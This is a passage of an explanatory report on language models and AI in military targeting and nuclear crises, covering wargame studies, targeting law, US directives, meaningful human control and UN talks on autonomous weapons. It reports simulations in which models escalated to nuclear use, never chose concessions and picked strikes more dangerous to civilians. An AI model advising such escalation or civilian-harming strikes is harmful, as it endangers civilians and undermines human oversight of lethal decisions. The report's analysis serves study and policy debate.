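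The models selected strikes that were more dangerous for civilians in later turns. Drinkall gave each kind of civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths based on the average of three real cases, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the strikes the models selected rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Because each value is based on only three cases, the rise is evidence of a shift towards more harmful targets rather than an estimate of deaths.

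Drinkall acknowledges that offering 15 kinds of strike among 30 actions may have encouraged attacks. He also had no human players for comparison and tested public models, not military versions. The targets were plainly labelled, so an officer reading a short plan would probably notice a strike on a refugee camp, whereas the school in Minab was labelled as a military site when it reached reviewers.

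### Escalation and inconsistency in earlier models

Drinkall adapted his simulation from Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Their simulation had eight countries, 27 possible actions and 14 turns. They ran five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no attack. Their escalation score gave −2 points for a peaceful step, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear action.

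In the scenario without an attack, the average score for GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26, and the model took an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per run. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none in any scenario. But in some runs of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers could not easily predict when. The base model of GPT-4, which had no safety training, chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time. Rivera and colleagues warned that people might follow such models' advice with little deliberation, which would in effect leave the model in charge.

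A fixed list of actions makes results easy to count, but a real adviser writes free text. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave five models the same crisis repeatedly and measured how much their answers differed in meaning. All five models gave substantively different answers. GPT-4's answers varied most, and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied least. Answers were more alike when the question concerned a specific incident, perhaps because fewer responses then made sense. Rewording the question without changing its meaning could also change the advice, so switching off random sampling doesn't solve the problem.

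*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a US–China crisis. Models and people agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion between players before stating the team's actions. A headquarters could therefore get different advice about the same crisis by changing the format of its request.

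### Nuclear weapons in Payne's crisis games

Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) as leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

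At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Neither side chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. The most conciliatory action either side took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lower level of escalation, and this rule turned both choices into all-out war.

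GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for using nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' other details. Still, a model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may give quite different advice when a staff officer writes that the president must answer within ten minutes.

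The rules of the game partly explain the refusal to concede. On each turn the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game, so a concession could only bring a player closer to defeat. Payne's game could not reward a bargain like the one that helped end the Cuban crisis in 1962, when Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey.

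He stresses that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the three he tested. Newer models have since replaced them, and there seems to be no comparable public test of these successors.

### How human players compare

People have been much more reluctant than language models to use nuclear weapons in wargames. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Reid Pauly (2018) studied records of US government wargames from 1958 to 1972 and found that senior players tended to avoid nuclear use. Those games had different rules from Payne's, so the players alone don't explain the difference. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may escalate because the academic literature they were trained on covers how conflicts escalate more than how they de-escalate, but nobody has tested this.

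Human advice also varies. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company where two underwriters pricing the same case typically differed by 55 per cent. Experts in a wargame also have different careers and beliefs, so variation in a language model's advice does not prove that it is a worse adviser. A fair test would give the same scenario to 50 human teams and to 50 runs of a model, then compare how much the decisions vary within each group.

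The source of the variation matters, though, because a commander who knows that one adviser is a cautious diplomat and another an aggressive pilot can allow for this when weighing their advice. The models in *Human vs. Machine* did not reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds and preferences. Replacing five officers with five runs of one model could therefore give a headquarters fewer points of view.

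These simulations show what models chose under invented rules. None gave a commander a model's advice, so they don't show how often an experienced officer would notice bad advice and reject it.

### Forecasting a war from a few past cases

A commander might also ask a model how likely a war is to succeed or escalate, and may get an exact percentage. That number could be conclusive only if it were based on many past cases that resemble the present one. The Russian statement that AI could eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation nonetheless suggests that such a number could be conclusive.

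The Correlates of War project, a widely used dataset, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Suppose the side that attacked first won 57 of them, or 60 per cent. Treating the wars as a random sample gives a range of about 50 to 70 per cent for the underlying chance of victory. But most of these wars took place without satellites, drones or nuclear weapons. If only five resemble the planned war and the attacker won three, the estimate is still 60 per cent, but the range widens to 15 to 95 per cent. No formula determines whether the planner should use many dissimilar wars or a few similar ones.

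The record on nuclear escalation is even thinner. Payne points out that nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and that no crisis between great powers has led to their use. He adds that their non-use may be due to luck. If historians count ten serious crises, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk of nuclear use per crisis is 26 per cent. The bound is 45 per cent if they count five crises and 14 per cent if they count 20. All three calculations wrongly assume that the crises were independent and equally dangerous.

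When a language model estimates a risk in a nuclear crisis at 8 per cent, it can draw only on the nuclear crises that have already happened. Asking several models doesn't add more cases, and their forecasting errors tend to be similar. The outcome of a single war can't show whether a forecast was right, because a 70 per cent chance of victory is compatible with both victory and defeat.

Statistical forecasts are still useful in war. A headquarters can test predictions of fuel use, vehicle breakdowns or the share of missiles that air defences stop, because these events happen often enough to compare forecasts with results. Base rates can also restrain overconfident leaders, whose intuition may be wrong. In February 2022, many Western officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. A model could help by listing the past wars it used and how they differ from the present one, instead of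 giving a single percentage.

### Nuclear warning and the 2024 statement

In a nuclear alert, leaders may have only minutes to judge such a risk. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps 10 to 15 minutes. Detecting the launch, checking it and reaching the president use up part of that time.

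On 9 November 1979, screens at US command centres showed a massive Soviet attack because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. The check worked because those sensors were independent of the exercise data, whereas a summary of the screens, however polished, would have repeated the error.

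The share of alarms that are real also depends on the base rate, which is the chance of an attack on a given day. Suppose a system detects every attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the base rate is one in a million, only about 1 per cent of alarms are real. If a crisis raises it to one in 1,000, about 91 per cent are. The warning system can't supply the base rate. It has to come from a forecast of escalation, which is limited by the same shortage of past cases.

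Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. If software cut the time needed to check sensor data from five minutes to one, they would have four more minutes. They would lose that benefit if they used the time to launch sooner, or if they trusted a summary whose sources they had no time to examine. Missile submarines give leaders far more time, because a country that can retaliate after an attack doesn't have to decide before the first missile lands.

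Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had said this together. The statement rules out, at least politically, letting software order a nuclear strike.

The joint statement leaves out early warning, intelligence analysis and the drafting of options. It does not define human control, provide any means of verification, or bind Russia or any other nuclear power. A president could have three minutes to choose among three attacks drafted by a language model and still meet its terms. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised more, committing to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" could cover the analysis of a warning. If the joint statement were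 extended in the same way, compliance would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell which software produced a briefing.

### Human plans first, dissent and repeated runs

The simplest way to keep a model from anchoring a staff is to have people write their own options before they see the model's. In the DASH experiments this took 16 to 19 minutes, and a headquarters planning for next week has that much time. Software can then check the human plans for mistakes in range or fuel and add plans of its own. This order uses the software for the work it did best. It fails if officers write a token plan because they expect the machine to do better, so the staff should save its plans with a timestamp and present them alongside the model's. In a nuclear alert there is no time for this, so people have to do the planning beforehand.

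A commander can also require the model to include options that differ in kind, such as using no force, waiting, or offering the opponent something. Payne's models never chose a concession, even with eight on the list, so the commander has to ask for such options explicitly. But a model that must include a peaceful option can write a weak one that makes the attack look better. A person should argue for each serious alternative, with access to the original reports and the right to change the question. A second language model is a weaker substitute because different models often make the same errors.

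Staff can find out how much a model's advice varies by asking it the same question many times. Suppose 14 of 20 runs recommend a blockade, four an air strike and two negotiation. A commander who sees all 20 can tell that the advice is unstable. If the model recommends an option 5 per cent of the time, 20 runs have only a 64 per cent chance of including it, while 60 runs have a 95 per cent chance. The staff should also reword the question, change the order of the reports and remove the deadline, because repeating identical text doesn't show how much the advice depends on these details.

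When 14 of 20 runs recommend a blockade, this shows that the model tends to recommend one, not that a blockade has a 70 per cent chance of being the best choice. If the reports behind the question are wrong, as with the false report on the Chinese ship's cargo, all 20 runs can recommend a bad plan. The staff should set the number of runs in advance and show every result, because a commander who already wants an air strike could otherwise keep asking until a run recommends one.

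## What law and military rules require of the human decision

A commander who approves a strike has the same legal duties whether the proposal came from a sergeant, a ranked list in Maven or a plan that a language model drafted. These come from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Most of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

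### What an attacker must establish

Under the rule of distinction, a force may attack only fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A structure is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A bridge can therefore stop being a lawful target within days if the front moves.

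If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. A similar presumption covers places that normally serve civilians, such as schools and houses. Some doubt always remains in war, so states don't read these presumptions as requiring certainty. When the United Kingdom joined the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual rejected the presumption until 2023. The revised manual tells commanders to treat people and objects as protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

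The attacker must also do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least reduce harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack.

Proportionality applies even when the target is plainly military. An attack is unlawful if the attacker can expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, so someone has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

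A detector helps with only part of this judgement. It can estimate from an image how likely an object is to be a rocket launcher, but not whether the crew has surrendered, what destroying the launcher would achieve at the time, or who is in the house behind it. An autonomous weapon makes the judgement harder. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. That person therefore has to judge a range of possible attacks in advance.

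### How courts judge a commander who was wrong

In autumn 1944 General Lothar Rendulic ordered German troops retreating through northern Norway to destroy homes and roads because he wrongly expected the Soviet army to pursue them. In 1948 a US military tribunal in Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on that charge, holding that it had to judge his decision by the situation as it appeared to him at the time.

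An honest belief isn't always enough to excuse a mistake. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. This "reasonable commander" standard excuses a mistake that careful people would also have made, but not one that a quick look at an available photograph would have prevented. For a learned system, the available information probably includes any record the force has of where the system fails.

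The law sets no maximum error rate. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that the certainty an attacker needs depends on the circumstances, including the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do. A soldier under fire from a window can act on evidence that would not justify bombing the same house a week later, so no fixed percentage would suit both cases. If the law required 95 per cent certainty, a force could also appear to comply by switching to a model with inflated confidence scores.

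Because the standard is flexible, it gives officers little guidance beforehand. Courts rarely hear such cases, and none appears to have decided how much a reasonable commander may rely on a machine-learning system.

### A recommendation with 90 per cent confidence

Suppose software gives a building a score of 0.9 for "weapons store", and the commander has half an hour to decide.

The score may not mean a 90 per cent chance that a building in this district is a weapons store. If the score was accurate on test data in which half the buildings were weapons stores, and only one building in ten here is a weapons store, the chance for the same image is 50 per cent. If only one in 100 is, the chance is about 8 per cent. The commander also has to ask when the sensor took the image and whether anyone has tested the software on buildings like this one.

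Even if the 90 per cent figure is right, a further check can be worth the time. Suppose other evidence is examined by an analyst who is correct in 84 per cent of cases and whose mistakes are independent of the software's. The chance that the software is right rises to 98 per cent if the analyst agrees with it and falls to 63 per cent if the analyst disagrees, which would happen in about 23 per cent of such cases. When half an hour is enough for this check, the duty to do everything feasible probably requires it, and a commander who skips it can't rely on the 90 per cent figure.

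The label doesn't establish whether the building is a lawful target today. Fighters may have emptied it last week, in which case destroying it might bring no military advantage. To judge proportionality, the commander also needs information that the score doesn't include: how many civilians are nearby, what the weapon would do to them, and whether a smaller weapon or a later strike would spare them.

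The remaining 10 per cent chance that the building is a home falls under the rule of distinction. A commander cannot count harm to the family inside as incidental and weigh it against the value of destroying the weapons, because if the building is a home, there are no weapons to destroy.

### Approving many targets at a known error rate

If the scores are well calibrated and a commander approves 1,000 such recommendations, about 100 will be wrong. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) apply this reasoning to Lavender. They assume that the reported error rate of about 10 per cent is correct, and argue that Israel accepted that it was virtually certain to attack people it was not allowed to attack, and so breached the rules of distinction and proportionality. The Israeli military disputes the account they rely on.

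The argument from certainty is too broad, because it would make any large campaign unlawful, with or without software. At 340 strikes a day, the pace of the Iran campaign, an error rate of only 1 per cent gives a 97 per cent chance of at least one wrong strike each day. The argument about precautions is stronger. If an officer spends 20 seconds on a name when 20 minutes were available, the force hasn't done everything feasible to verify it, whatever the error rate.

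Whether the 20 minutes were available depends on what caused the time pressure. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent scarcity of time, as in a nuclear alert, from induced scarcity, where superiors press reviewers to keep up with the machine. In the reporting they cite, target production in Gaza rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, and a source said superiors judged officers by how many targets they generated. A headquarters that sets a quota can hardly use the resulting lack of time as an excuse. But "feasible" includes military considerations, and a commander who strikes 1,000 targets on the first day may do so to catch the enemy by surprise. The law doesn't settle how much checking a commander may skip to achieve surprise.

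### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Developers of weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions must make sure that the people who command and use them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The directive does not require a human in the loop or ban any class of weapon.

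Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and a similar group must approve them again before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon attacks only within the time and area the commander intended, and that it breaks off or seeks further operator input if it cannot. If the algorithms, the missions or the expected enemy countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

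Several kinds of weapon need no senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The operator can select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but naming a model of tank and letting the weapon find examples doesn't count as selecting a target. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

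The directive applies only to weapons. It probably does not cover Maven, which recommends targets but does not launch anything, or a language model that drafts strike plans. The school in Minab was on a target list that people approved, and none of the directive's special reviews would have applied to the software that recommended the school.

The directive's definitions also fit statistical error awkwardly. It defines a "failure" as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as designed, so a detector that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, as it was in its tests, might not count as having failed. If such an error leads to the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack, the directive classes it as an "unintended engagement". Developers must reduce these engagements to "acceptable levels", but the directive gives no number.

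"Appropriate" has no definition either. CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, noted that the 2023 revision left the phrase unchanged and that it is central to the US position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities. US diplomats defended the flexibility in a 2018 paper, arguing that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. That is reasonable for missile defence, but it gives outsiders no way to prove that a given level was too low.

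### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the secretary of war 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised version appears to be public, so the January 2023 text is the latest known.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the update might contain. It orders faster adoption of AI, but also rigorous testing and systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A weapon could meet that definition even if a supervisor halted it only after its second wrong attack. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable but doesn't require anyone to approve individual strikes.

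The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes current practice as human in the loop and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so the statement does not conflict with the doctrine's account of possible future systems.

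The Pentagon's AI projects don't always follow its written principles. In October the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials responsible for 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. The office that helps staff apply the tenets had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026.

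### The reliability dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The January strategy's demand for "any lawful use" makes the law the only limit on what the Pentagon may do with a vendor's model. Anthropic refused to drop its exclusion of fully autonomous weapons, largely on grounds of reliability. In a February 2026 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence. But he said that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to power them, and that they could not match the judgement of trained troops. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

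A few hours before Amodei's statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had written that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. He wrote that it wanted permission to use AI for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The June memorandum turned this into policy by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that forces depend on.

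Neither side claimed that a language model could safely choose targets by itself today, but they disagreed about who should decide when one can. The vendor knows how its model was built and where it tends to fail, but it may know little about a classified operation and isn't accountable to voters. A commander also can't fully rely on a model that a company can withdraw during a war. But if the law is the only limit, somebody has to turn "everything feasible" into a test that a model can pass or fail, and no public military rule does so for a language model.

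Amodei did not say what error rate would be reliable enough. Anthropic's exclusion also did not cover decision support, which is the more common use and includes the reported use of Claude in Maven. A mistake in decision support can kill as many people as one in a fully autonomous weapon if the person approving the output is careless.

### Theories of meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential account of meaningful human control with two conditions. Tracking requires that the system respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use it, understood what it could do, and accepted moral responsibility for its effects.

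A weapon that satisfied tracking would hold its fire if a bus full of children drove into the target area, because its commander has reason to spare them. It wouldn't matter whether a person or the software held it back. A person could therefore press the button for every shot without having meaningful control, and an autonomous weapon could in principle be under meaningful human control.

Tracking is difficult to apply to a learned system because its response to reasons is statistical. If the system spares 98 of 100 buses in tests, the theory has no threshold for judging whether that is enough. Tracing is more practical because a force can check whether anyone in the chain knew that the detector's score dropped to 30 per cent in snow.

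Amoroso and colleagues extend the principle of meaningful human control to decision-support software. They argue that the people who decide must be able to assess whether the software's reading of the evidence is true, form a considered judgement of its recommendation, foresee the effects of acting on it, and reject it. The person serves partly as a fail-safe, so being present is not enough. They recommend interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training that makes officers both familiar with the system and sceptical of it. They don't test these measures, but experiments in which people decided before seeing the AI's advice give some support to slowing decisions down.

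In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, place, duration and scale, and a human supervisor who can step in or switch the weapon off in time.

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt proposes that commanders make their decisions earlier. A commander would specify in advance what an autonomous system may do and under which conditions, and would take responsibility for those instructions. Devitt compares this to a patient putting in writing which treatments doctors may give if the patient can no longer speak. The approach suits missile defence, but it depends on the commander foreseeing the situations that matter. For example, an instruction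 to attack launchers in a certain valley would not cover the case where a refugee camp appears there the next day.

The standards give different results for an officer who approves a recommendation after 20 seconds without examining the evidence.

| Standard | Does the approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Yes, because a person approved the action |
| Directive 3000.09 | Its design rule, possibly, if the weapon allows more judgement than the officer used. Decision-support software is outside it |
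| Tracking and tracing | No, unless the system already responds to the right reasons and someone informed takes responsibility |
| Extended control (Amoroso and colleagues) | No |
| ICRC position | No, because it calls for effective supervision |
| Meaningful human command | Only if the commander set sound limits beforehand, and then the approval adds nothing |
| Law of armed conflict | No, if further verification was feasible |

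The 20-second approval would also fail Drinkall's standard of "meaningful human deliberation," because the officer did not compare anything. The Pentagon official's phrase, "human in the loop," is therefore the weakest assurance an armed force can give.

### Who answers for an error nobody intended

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual committed a crime. Individual criminal responsibility is much narrower. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, an attack on civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intentionally directed it at them, and an honest mistake about what the target was usually rules that out. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, so an officer who approved targets without caring whether they were civilian might have been guilty there. A commander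 can be liable for failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but those subordinates must be people, because software can't commit a crime.

In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building that Taliban fighters had seized. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. No learned system was involved, so the lack of criminal punishment for unintended deaths predates military AI. Learned systems might make such punishment even less likely by giving everyone involved in a strike a plausible reason to have trusted someone or something else.

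Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving pilots who had rarely flown by hand at that height to handle a confusing situation. A targeting officer with 20 seconds for each name is in a similar position. When a malfunctioning drone hit the Chancellorsville, the Navy faulted the captain and three of the crew.

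Amoroso and colleagues describe an incentive to follow the software's recommendation that exists before any error occurs. An officer who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong will take the blame personally, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the AI. However, an inquiry can still find the officer who signed at fault, even if that officer followed the software in the hope of being excused.

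Defenders of existing rules reply that commanders have always been responsible for how they use imperfect weapons. Suppose half of an artillery battery's shells land within 200 metres of the aim point. Nobody knows where the next shell will fall, but a commander who fires at a target 150 metres from a school is responsible for that decision. On this view, a classifier's error rate is another known imperfection, and the commander is responsible for choosing to use the classifier in a particular place.

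The comparison with artillery holds if the force has measured the system's errors under the relevant conditions and told the commander what they are. Gunners have tables showing how shells scatter, and the misses cluster around the aim point. A classifier's misses can be anywhere in the area it searches, and their rate can change with the weather or the enemy's camouflage. If the force hasn't given the commander this information, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever fielded the system without measuring its errors. The directive identifies the senior officials who must approve the fielding of most autonomous weapons, but no comparable list exists for software that only makes recommendations.

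In the United States, it is hard to hold the company that sold the system liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications and the equipment matched them. The contractor must also have warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. This gives vendors a legal reason to report where their models fail. It is less clear what counts as a reasonably precise specification for a model whose behaviour nobody wrote down.

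### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. On 4 September 2026, its expert group agreed on a final report with possible elements of an international instrument but did not decide whether that instrument should be binding (Prompt Media, *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială*, 2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups urged the convention's review conference in November to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol.

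The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without that mandate. Governments instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting, said the text could be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

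About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some formal sessions were cancelled earlier in the week because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Russia has long argued that existing law is enough. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, such as its 2023 political declaration on military AI. Ukraine supported or was willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), although its own forces rely on drones that steer themselves in the last seconds.

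In 2018 China backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon qualifies, so its position is further from the treaty supporters' than it sounds. To fall under the ban, a weapon would have to operate without human involvement from start to finish, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An attack drone with a working abort button would be outside the ban. In a later paper, China distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones.

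Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Most countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and several European states have recently withdrawn. In October, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly in favor of negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. The vote suggests that many states would join a separate treaty, but the treaty would bind few of the countries that build the most advanced systems.

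A strong treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave most of the targeting process unchanged. Lavender and Maven recommend targets to people, so a ban on weapons that attack without human intervention wouldn't apply to them. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a binding treaty that covers decision support too. Failing that, they suggest that each state write the requirements into its own military manuals, which it could do without consensus in Geneva. An armed force could begin by stating how long a reviewer must have for each target and what evidence the reviewer must see.
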